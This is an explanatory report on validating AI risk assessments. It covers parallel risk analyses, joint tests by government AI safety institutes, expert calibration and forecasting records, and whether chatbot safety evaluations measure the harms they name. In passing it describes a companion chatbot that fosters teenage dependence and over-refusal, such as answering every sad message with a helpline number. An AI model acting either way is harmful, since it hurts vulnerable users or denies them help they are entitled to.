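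A reality check is the most direct test of a risk analysis, but it usually doesn't work for rare disasters. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) gives the example of an analysis that predicts one accident in a million years for a plant that will run for forty. Suppose the true rate is a hundred times higher, at one in 10,000 years. The plant still has a 99.6% chance of running for forty years without an accident, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the analysis was right. Reality checks work better for common events, such as the failure of a component or a harm that affects 2% of a chatbot's users.

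Parallel analysis can show that a method is inaccurate, because teams that get very different answers cannot all be right. Rae and colleagues found that estimates in several benchmark exercises commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and sometimes by as much as a million. They conclude that quantitative risk analysis, as practised, does not estimate overall risk accurately enough for the decisions that depend on it. Aven also concludes that such analyses do not in general meet scientific criteria for reliability and validity, though some do under certain conditions.

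Defenders of quantitative risk analysis reply that bad analyses do not discredit good ones, and that producing the numbers can improve safety even if the final figure is wrong, for example by showing where engineers need more information. Rae and colleagues find this second claim plausible but untested. The teams in the exercises they reviewed could also choose their own methods, so the results show how much practice varies rather than how well the best method works.

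Reviewers have to separate good analyses from bad ones, a task Rae and colleagues call a "black art". They give reviewers a long list of flaws to look for, including a result that exactly meets a target someone else has set and the assumption that a system is safe whenever it works as designed. The second flaw is especially relevant to companion chatbots, because a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking until two in the morning may be working as designed.

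Goerlandt and colleagues found a shortage of validation research, so there is little evidence on how well any of these checks work. An assessor with the resources for more than one should therefore combine them. A reviewer can find out why two teams disagree, and observed harms can show which team's assessment was more accurate.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

Some AI researchers are now building quantitative risk models like those used for the ammonia store. They divide the path to a harm into steps, give each step a number with a range of uncertainty, and combine the numbers into an estimate of the overall risk.

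*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a field such as cybercrime into representative scenarios and builds a separate model for each. Because there is little historical data, experts supply many of the numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. It first estimates the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, and then how much AI adds. A computer then runs the model many times, drawing each value at random from its estimated range, to produce a range of possible totals. Nine experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario, and language models made estimates on a larger scale. Only one expert reviewed each model of the risk without AI, so the peer review was fairly limited.

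*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares this scenario approach with one that uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The scenario approach estimates how much harm to expect, while the threshold approach estimates how likely a risk is to cross a limit that would trigger action, such as pausing a release. The two overlap because the cyberattack models also use Bayesian networks to estimate the risk without AI.

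Assumptions about how causes are linked can change the result of an assessment. Suppose 20% of the companion chatbot's teenage users are lonely, 10% use the app every night, and a fifth of those in both groups become dependent. If loneliness and nightly use are unrelated, 2% of users are in both groups (0.2 × 0.1) and 0.4% become dependent. But if all the nightly users are lonely, 10% are in both groups and 2% become dependent. The company claimed fewer than 2% would become dependent, so its claim passes under the first assumption and fails under the second, even though the survey figures are the same.

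A Bayesian network can represent this link, but requires more probabilities. If dependence has three possible causes, each present or absent, the network needs a probability for each of the eight combinations. With ten causes, it needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models assume their parameters are independent. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify more complex models, which may look more accurate without being so.

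The paper recommends using several models with different structures. It argues that confidence should increase when their estimates agree, and that any disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. It adds that agreement on which safeguard would help most may be more useful than an accurate estimate of the total.

In ASSURANCE, teams whose estimates differed enormously still ranked many accidents similarly. A company can use such a ranking to decide what to fix first, but not to tell whether a risk is below a threshold such as 2%. Agreement between teams is also weaker evidence when their models share inputs. For example, two teams that ask the same language model to play the expert may get matching numbers because their estimates came from the same source.

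The paper is mainly about catastrophic misuse of AI and loss of control. It leaves out algorithmic bias, but says some of the methodological questions may also apply to such harms.

### Joint tests by government institutes

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean governments' AI safety institutes each tested the language model Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores, out of 100, on school mathematics problems and reading comprehension.

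| Institute | Mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes' scores on the mathematics problems differed, even though the problems have known answers. When the institutes shared their code and records, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. Singapore's correction cut the error rate from 10.1% to 3.8% without any change to the model.

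The gap in reading comprehension arose instead because the American team had spent longer on its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. None of the scores is a mistake. The American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the others are closer to what a casual user would get. An assessor has to decide which of these the claim is about.

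Sharing code helped the institutes find real errors, but it also made their corrected results less independent. A team that learns its score is unusually low will look hard for mistakes, while teams whose scores agree may not look at all. Publishing Singapore's original score as well was therefore right. The institutes also discussed registering their methods before testing.

In later exercises, participants divided the work more. Nine institutes and government offices took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that Singapore ran the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while France and South Korea ran variations. Other participants helped translate the tasks and analyse results in their own languages.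 According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), three members ran the cybersecurity tests.

A report with nine participants may contain fewer than nine independent assessments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the institutes' roles in all three published exercises and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published reports may leave out some of the participants' work. Dividing the work let the institutes cover more languages, but it provides less evidence about whether another institute would have reached the same result.

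The human reviewers in the third exercise were not fully independent either, because they could see the verdicts of the language models that had scored the same material. Adan and colleagues report that the reviewers still disagreed with the models' verdicts in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Reviewers who had not seen the verdicts might have disagreed more.

The cybersecurity tests also show how much results can vary within a single team. On one benchmark, one of the models had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks, solving each on some attempts and failing it on others. Two institutes that each ran every task once could therefore get different scores even with identical methods. Repeating each task reduced the uncertainty, but going beyond five attempts reduced it little further.

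All three exercises compared test results. Unlike the ASSURANCE teams, the institutes were not asked to decide for themselves which harms to look for and how likely those harms were.

### A parallel assessment of the companion chatbot

The company with the companion chatbot could arrange a full comparison before it starts its trial with teenagers. It could then use the trial's results as a partial check on the teams' estimates.

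Six teams would be a reasonable number. If the company draws teams at random from all those qualified to do the work, the range of their estimates will miss the median for the whole group only if they all fall on the same side of it. The chance of this is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, with three teams and about 3% with six. Real teams are not a random draw, so the company should look for variety, for instance by including specialists in adolescent mental health, safety engineers and researchers who study how people use technology. Ideally a regulator would choose the teams, because the company has an interest in the result.

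Every team would receive:

- the company's written claim and the cost definition of dependence;
- access to the version planned for release, so that each team can run its own tests;
- the same records of how adults use the app, with names and other identifying details removed;
- the answers to every question any team asks.

Each team would choose its own scenarios and method without guidance from the company, because the company wants to see how much these choices vary. Each team would submit its method before it began and its results before it saw any other team's. The results would include the harms the team considered, its estimate of the share of teenagers who would become dependent, the range around that estimate, and the first change it would make to the app.

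In a second round, the organisers would give all the teams the same assumptions, one at a time. They might first set how many teenagers use the app at night, then how many are lonely. The ASSURANCE coordinators changed several assumptions at once, which makes it harder to tell how much each one mattered. The table shows invented results.

| Team | First estimate | With shared assumptions | First change to the app |
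|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 0.9% | Turn off evening notifications |
| B | 0.6% | 1.1% | Turn off evening notifications |
| C | 1.2% | 1.3% | Turn off evening notifications |
| D | 2.4% | 1.5% | Turn off evening notifications |
| E | 4% | 1.8% | Limit use at night |
| F | 9% | 6% | Turn off evening notifications |

Using shared assumptions reduces the spread of the teams' estimates from a factor of 30 to about 7. Five of the six teams now support the company's claim, but the company should not dismiss Team F's result just because the other teams disagree. Suppose Team F was the only one to count teenagers who stop using the app because it has harmed them. The other five would then have missed part of the harm, and the company would need to follow up everyone who drops out of its trial. The company can turn off the evening notifications straight away, since five teams recommend this and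 it has little downside even if their estimates are wrong.

The exercise could also help to validate the assessment method. The teams would need to assess several other apps, because assessing only one would not test whether they can tell a dangerous app from a safer one. A regulator could pay for this once and use the results to judge later assessments by single teams. For example, if teams using the method typically differ by a factor of five, one team's estimate of 1% is not good evidence that the true figure is below 2%.

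## Scoring expert judgement against known answers

The six teams' first estimates for the companion chatbot ranged from 0.3% to 9%, and comparing the teams cannot show which was closest to the truth. To find out, someone has to ask experts questions with known answers and score the replies. The answers may already exist but be hidden from the experts, or they may become known soon. For example, the company could ask a panel what share of its adult users deleted the app within a month of signing up, which the company can look up but the panel can't.

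Experts also have to answer with numbers because people mean very different things by a phrase such as "medium likelihood" (Rae and Alexander).

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. An event that happens counts as 1, and one that doesn't counts as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose an expert gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first happens. The squared differences between her forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and her score is their average, 0.18. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always says 0.5 would score 0.25. The expert did better than always saying 0.5, but her forecast of 0.7 accounts for nearly all of her score.

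Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. If an expert thinks the probability is p but reports q, her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero only if q equals p, so exaggerating a risk to get attention makes the expected score worse.

Scores are comparable only if forecasters answered the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others. If one app in twenty causes serious harm, an assessor who gives every app a 5% chance, the base rate, needs no skill to score 0.0475, which is far better than 0.18. An assessor who gives the dangerous app 60% and the other nineteen 2% each would score 0.008.

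### Discussion, Delphi rounds and averages

The most familiar way to combine expert judgements is to have the experts discuss the question as a group. This works well for a crossword clue, because everyone can see that the right answer fits. Risk estimates are harder to check, so the group may follow its most confident member or drift towards the majority. Rae and Alexander still think discussion can help if people share their information as well as their estimates, hear minority views, and then revise their answers individually.

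In the Delphi method, experts exchange reasons anonymously, so a junior researcher can disagree with a famous professor without knowing it. However, people can still move towards the middle of the group's answers just because most of the others are there.

Averaging needs no contact between experts. Suppose the true rate of dependence is 4% and three experts say 1%, 3% and 8%. They are wrong by 3, 1 and 4 points, but their average is exactly right because the low and high errors cancel. If they had said 1%, 2% and 3%, the average would be wrong by 2 points, the same as the experts' average error. The error of the average is never larger than the experts' average error, but averaging cannot correct an error they all share.

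### Cooke's classical model

A simple average gives every expert the same weight. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, known as the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers choose perhaps ten of these calibration questions from the experts' own field, and only the organisers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, chosen so that she thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.

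If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her range, 5% above it, and 45% in each of the two bands within it. The expert in the table did much worse.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected out of 10 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 0.5 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 4.5 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% points | 4.5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.5 | 3 |

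Cooke's test measures the gap between the observed shares (s) and the expected shares (p):

2N × Σ s ln(s/p) = 20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)] ≈ 15.0

Comparing this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.002, which means a well-calibrated expert would score at least this badly in only about one test in 500. Her ranges were much too narrow, containing only four of the ten answers when they should have contained about nine. If the four counts had been 1, 4, 5 and 0, the statistic would have been 1.5 and the p-value 0.68.

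The p-value is the expert's score for statistical accuracy. An expert could get a good score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke multiplies it by a score for informativeness, which rises as the ranges get narrower. The product determines the expert's weight, as in this invented panel:

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
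| Nadia | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 62% |
| Greg | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 38% |
| Helen | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | Less than 1% |

Helen gave the narrowest ranges and might well have sounded the most authoritative in a meeting, but her estimates barely affect the result.

The organisers then combine the experts' whole probability distributions, because averaging the ends of their ranges can produce a range that all the experts consider very unlikely. For example, if one expert puts the rate of dependence between 0% and 1% and another between 10% and 11%, the averaged range is 5% to 6%.

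### The case against expert risk estimates, and Cooke's reply

Rae and Alexander reviewed research from several fields and concluded that nobody has shown that experts can estimate the risk of major accidents accurately. They accept that experts know more than other people, but doubt that this knowledge helps with rare events. In one experiment they cite, insurance underwriters, who dealt with death rates at work, estimated those rates in the population only slightly better than lay people did. For major accidents, experts have far less data to learn from.

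Risk experts also get little feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an engineer who estimates that a plant will have one serious accident in a million years will retire without learning whether the estimate was accurate. Experience therefore doesn't make her better at the task. Experts can also be more confident than lay people without being more accurate.

Earlier comparisons of experts with the public do not establish whether experts estimate risk more accurately. In one influential set of studies, the "experts" included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist. A later review of eight other studies found that none measured the accuracy of the experts' estimates. Rae and Alexander conclude that organisations should not treat expert estimates as objective measurements of risk.

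In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) reply with results from 49 studies that used Cooke's method. The 516 experts answered calibration questions on subjects such as volcanoes, food prices after Brexit and antibiotic resistance. Only 133 (26%) passed the calibration test at the usual 5% level, which supports much of Rae and Alexander's complaint. But most of the studies included at least one expert who passed, so testing can identify people whose ranges deserve more trust.

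Cooke and colleagues tested whether those experts were just lucky. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts, each with a random mix of the real experts' answers. If luck explained the differences between experts, about 2 of the 49 real panels should have had an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions. In fact, 20 did, so some experts are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

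The researchers also calculated weights from about 80% of each study's calibration questions, tested the combined forecasts on the remaining questions, and repeated this with different splits. Weighting by performance gave a better combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower ranges, while average statistical accuracy was slightly lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). An assessor mainly worried about false reassurance may reasonably prefer equal weights.

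Performance weights also brought the central estimates closer to the truth. The error from a simple average of the experts' middle estimates was 1.43 times the error from a weighted average. But the paper does not describe holding back any questions for this comparison, so the result may overstate the benefit of the weights. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights gave much of the same improvement without any test scores.

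Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that calibration questions reward skill at expressing uncertainty, so a cautious outsider could outscore a knowledgeable but overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why it should not carry over to the questions the organisers care about. The 49 studies provide evidence that performance carries over from one calibration question to another, but much less evidence about the questions that prompted the studies, because many of those answers will not be available for years.

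The method also takes time. Organisers need to know the subject well to find good calibration questions, and Cooke and colleagues say that finding analysts who can run and explain the method is even harder. For the companion chatbot, unpublished figures on adult users would make good calibration questions. If an expert did well on them, that would be some evidence that their ranges for teenagers are trustworthy, though teenagers may behave differently.

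### Clinical judgement and statistical prediction

Psychologists have compared expert predictions with those of simple formulas since at least the 1950s. In a typical study, a clinician and a formula both predict which patients will relapse or which prisoners will reoffend, and the researchers later check which predictions were right.

Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, limited to mental health practitioners, found that formulas were 13% more accurate in its most rigorous comparisons.

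Formulas have a modest advantage over experts, and in many studies the two did about equally well. But a formula takes very little effort to apply and always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so there is good reason to use one even when it only matches the experts.

These results apply only where there are enough past cases to build a formula. A company with records of thousands of adult users could probably use their loneliness scores and nightly use to predict which of them will become dependent, but it couldn't build such a formula for teenagers because it has no such records for them. A formula also ignores anything its designers left out. If a boy's only close friend moved away last week, a counsellor would take that into account, but a formula based on hours of use would not.

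### What the Delphi study of 24 AI risks shows

The MIT-led Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is a much larger exercise in expert judgement, but nobody has yet been able to score its results. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. They rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

The experts considered two scenarios for the period to 2030. In one, governments and companies take no additional precautions against AI risks. In the other, they take practical and cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

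| Risk | No additional precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no additional precautions are taken. It rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for dealing with the risks.

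Saeri and colleagues counted ratings of vulnerability and responsibility as a consensus only if at least 90% were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched it exactly. They set no such rule for severity, and the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The percentages in the table are therefore averages of conflicting opinions, although a reader could easily mistake them for a consensus.

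The experts had two chances to read other people's reasons and change their minds, so where they agreed, they are less likely to have misunderstood the question. But the survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, so an unchanged rating may only mean that a busy expert clicked past it. The panel may also share a bias, because only 163 of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to take part.

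The results also depend on the question. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth when people who said they knew the subject rated its severity. This may be because none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale was specifically psychological. A company that relied on the severity ranking might wrongly conclude that its chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers is unimportant.

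The probabilities of catastrophe will be easier to judge in 2030. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one over the period would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be some evidence that the panel's figures were too high, but weaker evidence if the risks tend to occur together, as Saeri and colleagues think likely. Scorers would also need to agree on whether a catastrophe had happened, which is much harder for a worldwide collapse of democracy than for a million deaths. No outcome can settle who *should* be responsible, because that is partly a question of values.

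### The record of AI forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress now have known outcomes. In 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI and other threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172.

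Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that continues the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though it still didn't clearly beat continuing the trend.

The forecasters erred in both directions. They expected green hydrogen to become cheap much sooner than it did, but they underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%.

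In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of AI progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026.

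Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. On that question alone, his Brier score is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. He found that AI experts did better than superforecasters but still forecast progress that was too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Forecasts for 2025 alone look more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was close on four of the five benchmarks it discusses and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills.

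These results mostly concern what AI can do and how much money it makes. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on employment and GDP by now, even though many of them underestimated its abilities. So someone who predicts test scores well may still be poor at predicting how many people a system will harm, and vice versa.

AI systems can now make forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was not statistically significant. An assessor can therefore get a good second opinion cheaply on many ordinary questions. But the company wants to know how many teenagers would become dependent *if* it opened the app to them, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says researchers still need to find out how well AI answers conditional questions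 of this kind.

### The dispute over probabilities of AI catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones. There are no comparable past cases for extinction from AI, and no reliable theory for calculating its probability. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

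A good track record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose the true chance is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%. She has overestimated it 10,000-fold, but her expected Brier score is only about 0.0001 worse than if she had given the true figure. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would have the better Brier score.

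That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each score separately. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and tens of thousands of questions would be enough if the other assumptions held. This is a good reason to give all experts the same questions, but tens of thousands is still far more than any panel will answer.

Defenders of forecasting reply that explicit numbers at least help people see where they disagree, which is useful in a debate full of vague warnings. A government that decides not to restrict AI also relies on a judgement about the risk, even if it never states one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it can make sense to give a probability to a unique event. They object to using these particular numbers to justify limits on people's freedom, and they place the burden of proof on those who want the limits.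 Someone who thinks the burden should fall on the companies creating the risk could agree with them about forecasting and still favour restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument on whether anyone can validate the extinction estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the resolved questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. This leaves the estimates unconfirmed, but it doesn't show that they are too high.

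The objection is much weaker for common harms such as emotional dependence, because a trial can show whether an expert was right and help her improve her next estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects.

### What experts do best

Experts have a clearer advantage when they explain how something would happen. Rae and Alexander think expert judgement deserves special weight when the experts understand the causes well and the problem has clear limits, as when an engineer works out whether a bridge will hold a given load. Similarly, a psychologist may be able to explain why a notification at bedtime would keep an anxious 14-year-old awake without knowing how many 14-year-olds it would affect.

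Experts can also identify harms that nobody has counted yet, whereas a formula can only predict an outcome that someone has already chosen. The seven teams that assessed the ammonia store all identified the most important accidents, even though their estimates for one pipe differed by a factor of 20,000. Environmental assessors seldom missed an impact but often misjudged its size. Both examples come from industries with long experience of what can go wrong, so AI experts may overlook more.

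Disagreement between experts is also useful. If two psychologists expect the chatbot's memory of past conversations to have opposite effects, the company can test the effect in its trial, for instance by switching the memory off for half the teenagers.

The company could therefore first ask each expert privately which harms to look for, how each would come about and what its first sign would be. It could then ask for probabilities and for answers to ten calibration questions about adult users. If an expert's ranges miss six of the ten answers, as in the worked example, the company should give her percentages little weight but still check every harm on her list.

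## Checking that a model test measures the harm it names

Once the experts have named the harms, the company can test its chatbot for some of them before any teenager uses the app. The evaluator scores the chatbot's reply to each test prompt by a fixed rule. One prompt might be a conversation in which a 14-year-old boy says he is skipping a friend's party to stay in and chat. The rule might be that any reply encouraging him to stay in fails. People can score the replies, but evaluators often use another AI model, which can score thousands cheaply. The result is a failure rate, such as 20 failures in 500 conversations, or 4%.

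Companies rely heavily on these scores. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic uses them to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what its next round of safety training should cover. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests. A validator has to find out whether a better score means less of the harm the test names.

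### Items that cover the definition

The validator can start by comparing the test items with the written definition of the harm. One definition says that a dependent teenager turns to the chatbot first, finds it hard to cut down and has lost something because of it. A test made up of conversations about skipped parties covers lost friendships, but it leaves out lost sleep and the girl who says she wants to use the app less. To find such gaps, the company can draw a grid with the parts of the definition down one side and levels of severity along the other, then ask a school counsellor to place each item in a cell. Empty cells show what the test leaves out. Even if every cell is filled, the test covers only the ways a chatbot might *encourage* dependence, because simulated users can't become dependent.

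The items also need to catch over-refusal, which means refusing or hedging when the model should help. A chatbot that answers every sad message with a helpline number would pass a test that measured only harmful replies, but it would be useless to a boy who has had a bad day at school. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* therefore recommends measuring both. Anthropic wrote this guidance for a $5 million grant programme that Vota (2026) describes in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*.

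Anthropic had already made this mistake itself, as its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes. The company ran BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes that gives a bias score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some of its models scored 0, and the team thought it had made progress. It learned that the models weren't answering the questions at all only after one of BBQ's developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether they were.

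### Agreement with other tests of the same harm

If two tests measure the same harm, they should put models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 56 benchmarks on 53 language models. Of the benchmarks, 39 concerned safety and 17 concerned abilities such as reasoning. The researchers dropped eight that did not rank models reliably and grouped the rest by the concept each one claimed to measure. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

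Benchmarks of the same ability agreed consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore report a bias benchmark on which its model ranks well and omit one on which it ranks badly, even though both results are accurate.

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several separate things, and a model that writes stereotyped stories need not also give women worse salary advice. Similarly, the Apgar score that doctors use for newborn babies combines five signs that need not go together. This is a reasonable defence of the individual benchmarks, but a hospital that reads "low bias" in a brochure still doesn't know which kind of bias the developer tested.

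In another of their results, the rankings of models for gender and race within one benchmark resembled each other more than the gender rankings from different benchmarks did. This is harder to defend, because benchmarks that measure gender bias should rank models similarly for gender. The way a benchmark was built seems to have affected the rankings more than which group it was about.

### Separating the harm from general ability

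A test can also measure the wrong thing consistently. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at noticing that the text doesn't say. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

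Developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model. A developer could improve its model's reasoning, see the BBQ score rise, and announce that the model is less biased, even though its stereotypes had not changed.

General ability can also make a model look worse. In DecodingTrust-Fair, another benchmark, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as race, gender and education. The model scores worse if its predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned more about real inequality may predict larger differences and so get a worse score. Models that ranked higher on knowledge benchmarks tended to rank lower on this one, and this relationship was stronger than the one between its rankings and those on other bias benchmarks.

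Control questions can help separate the two. An evaluator could also tell the model that a red box and a blue box are in the same van and ask which is heavier. A model that guesses here too probably has a reasoning problem, while one that guesses only about Maria and John is probably relying on a stereotype. For the companion chatbot, the evaluator could check whether the model can still give the user's age correctly after 40 messages. If it can't say that she is 14, its bad advice may come from poor memory, and the company would need a different remedy.

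The study gave much more support to tests of refusal and over-refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as one would expect if the two kinds of test measure opposite mistakes. This supports Anthropic's advice to measure both. However, the study did not control for general ability in all its comparisons, so some of the other correlations may partly reflect strong models doing well at most things.

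### Rewording and repetition

Small changes in format that should not affect a model's score sometimes do. Anthropic found in 2023 that accuracy on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, could change by about 5% if the evaluator labelled the options (1) instead of (A) or added a space before the answer. Four of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues dropped had a similar weakness. They required free-text answers to match a stored answer exactly, so a model that wrote "The answer is Paris" could be marked wrong if the stored answer was "Paris".

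To check a test of the companion chatbot, the evaluator can rewrite each scenario with slang, spelling mistakes or a different opening, and see whether the failure rate changes. Some changes should alter the replies. For example, a good chatbot may respond differently to a message about drinking if the user is 14 rather than 34. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which changes ought to matter, because otherwise any result can look like a success.

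Evaluators need to run each scenario more than once because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. If it fails a scenario 5% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have a 40% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Anthropic recommends running several attempts and averaging the scores, which works well for comparing versions. For severe failures, such as helping a teenager hide self-harm, evaluators should also report how many scenarios failed at least once, because an average can hide rare failures.

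### Checking an AI scorer against people

The evaluator can check an AI scorer the same way as Priya and Dan, by having qualified people score a sample of the same conversations without seeing the AI's scores. If those people apply different standards, as the three psychiatrists did, an AI scorer that agrees with one of them will disagree with another.

Anthropic's wellbeing guidance recommends comparing the scorer's judgements with those of human experts and publishing how closely they agree. It also suggests splitting a broad judgement into several pass-or-fail questions, reading some transcripts by hand and considering a different model as scorer. It lists using a model to grade itself or a closely related model as a common fault, since the grader may share a blind spot with the model it grades.

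Anthropic does let its models assess themselves for another purpose, detecting misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude, Anthropic's model, judges after each reply whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so they don't show how often either would agree with a person.

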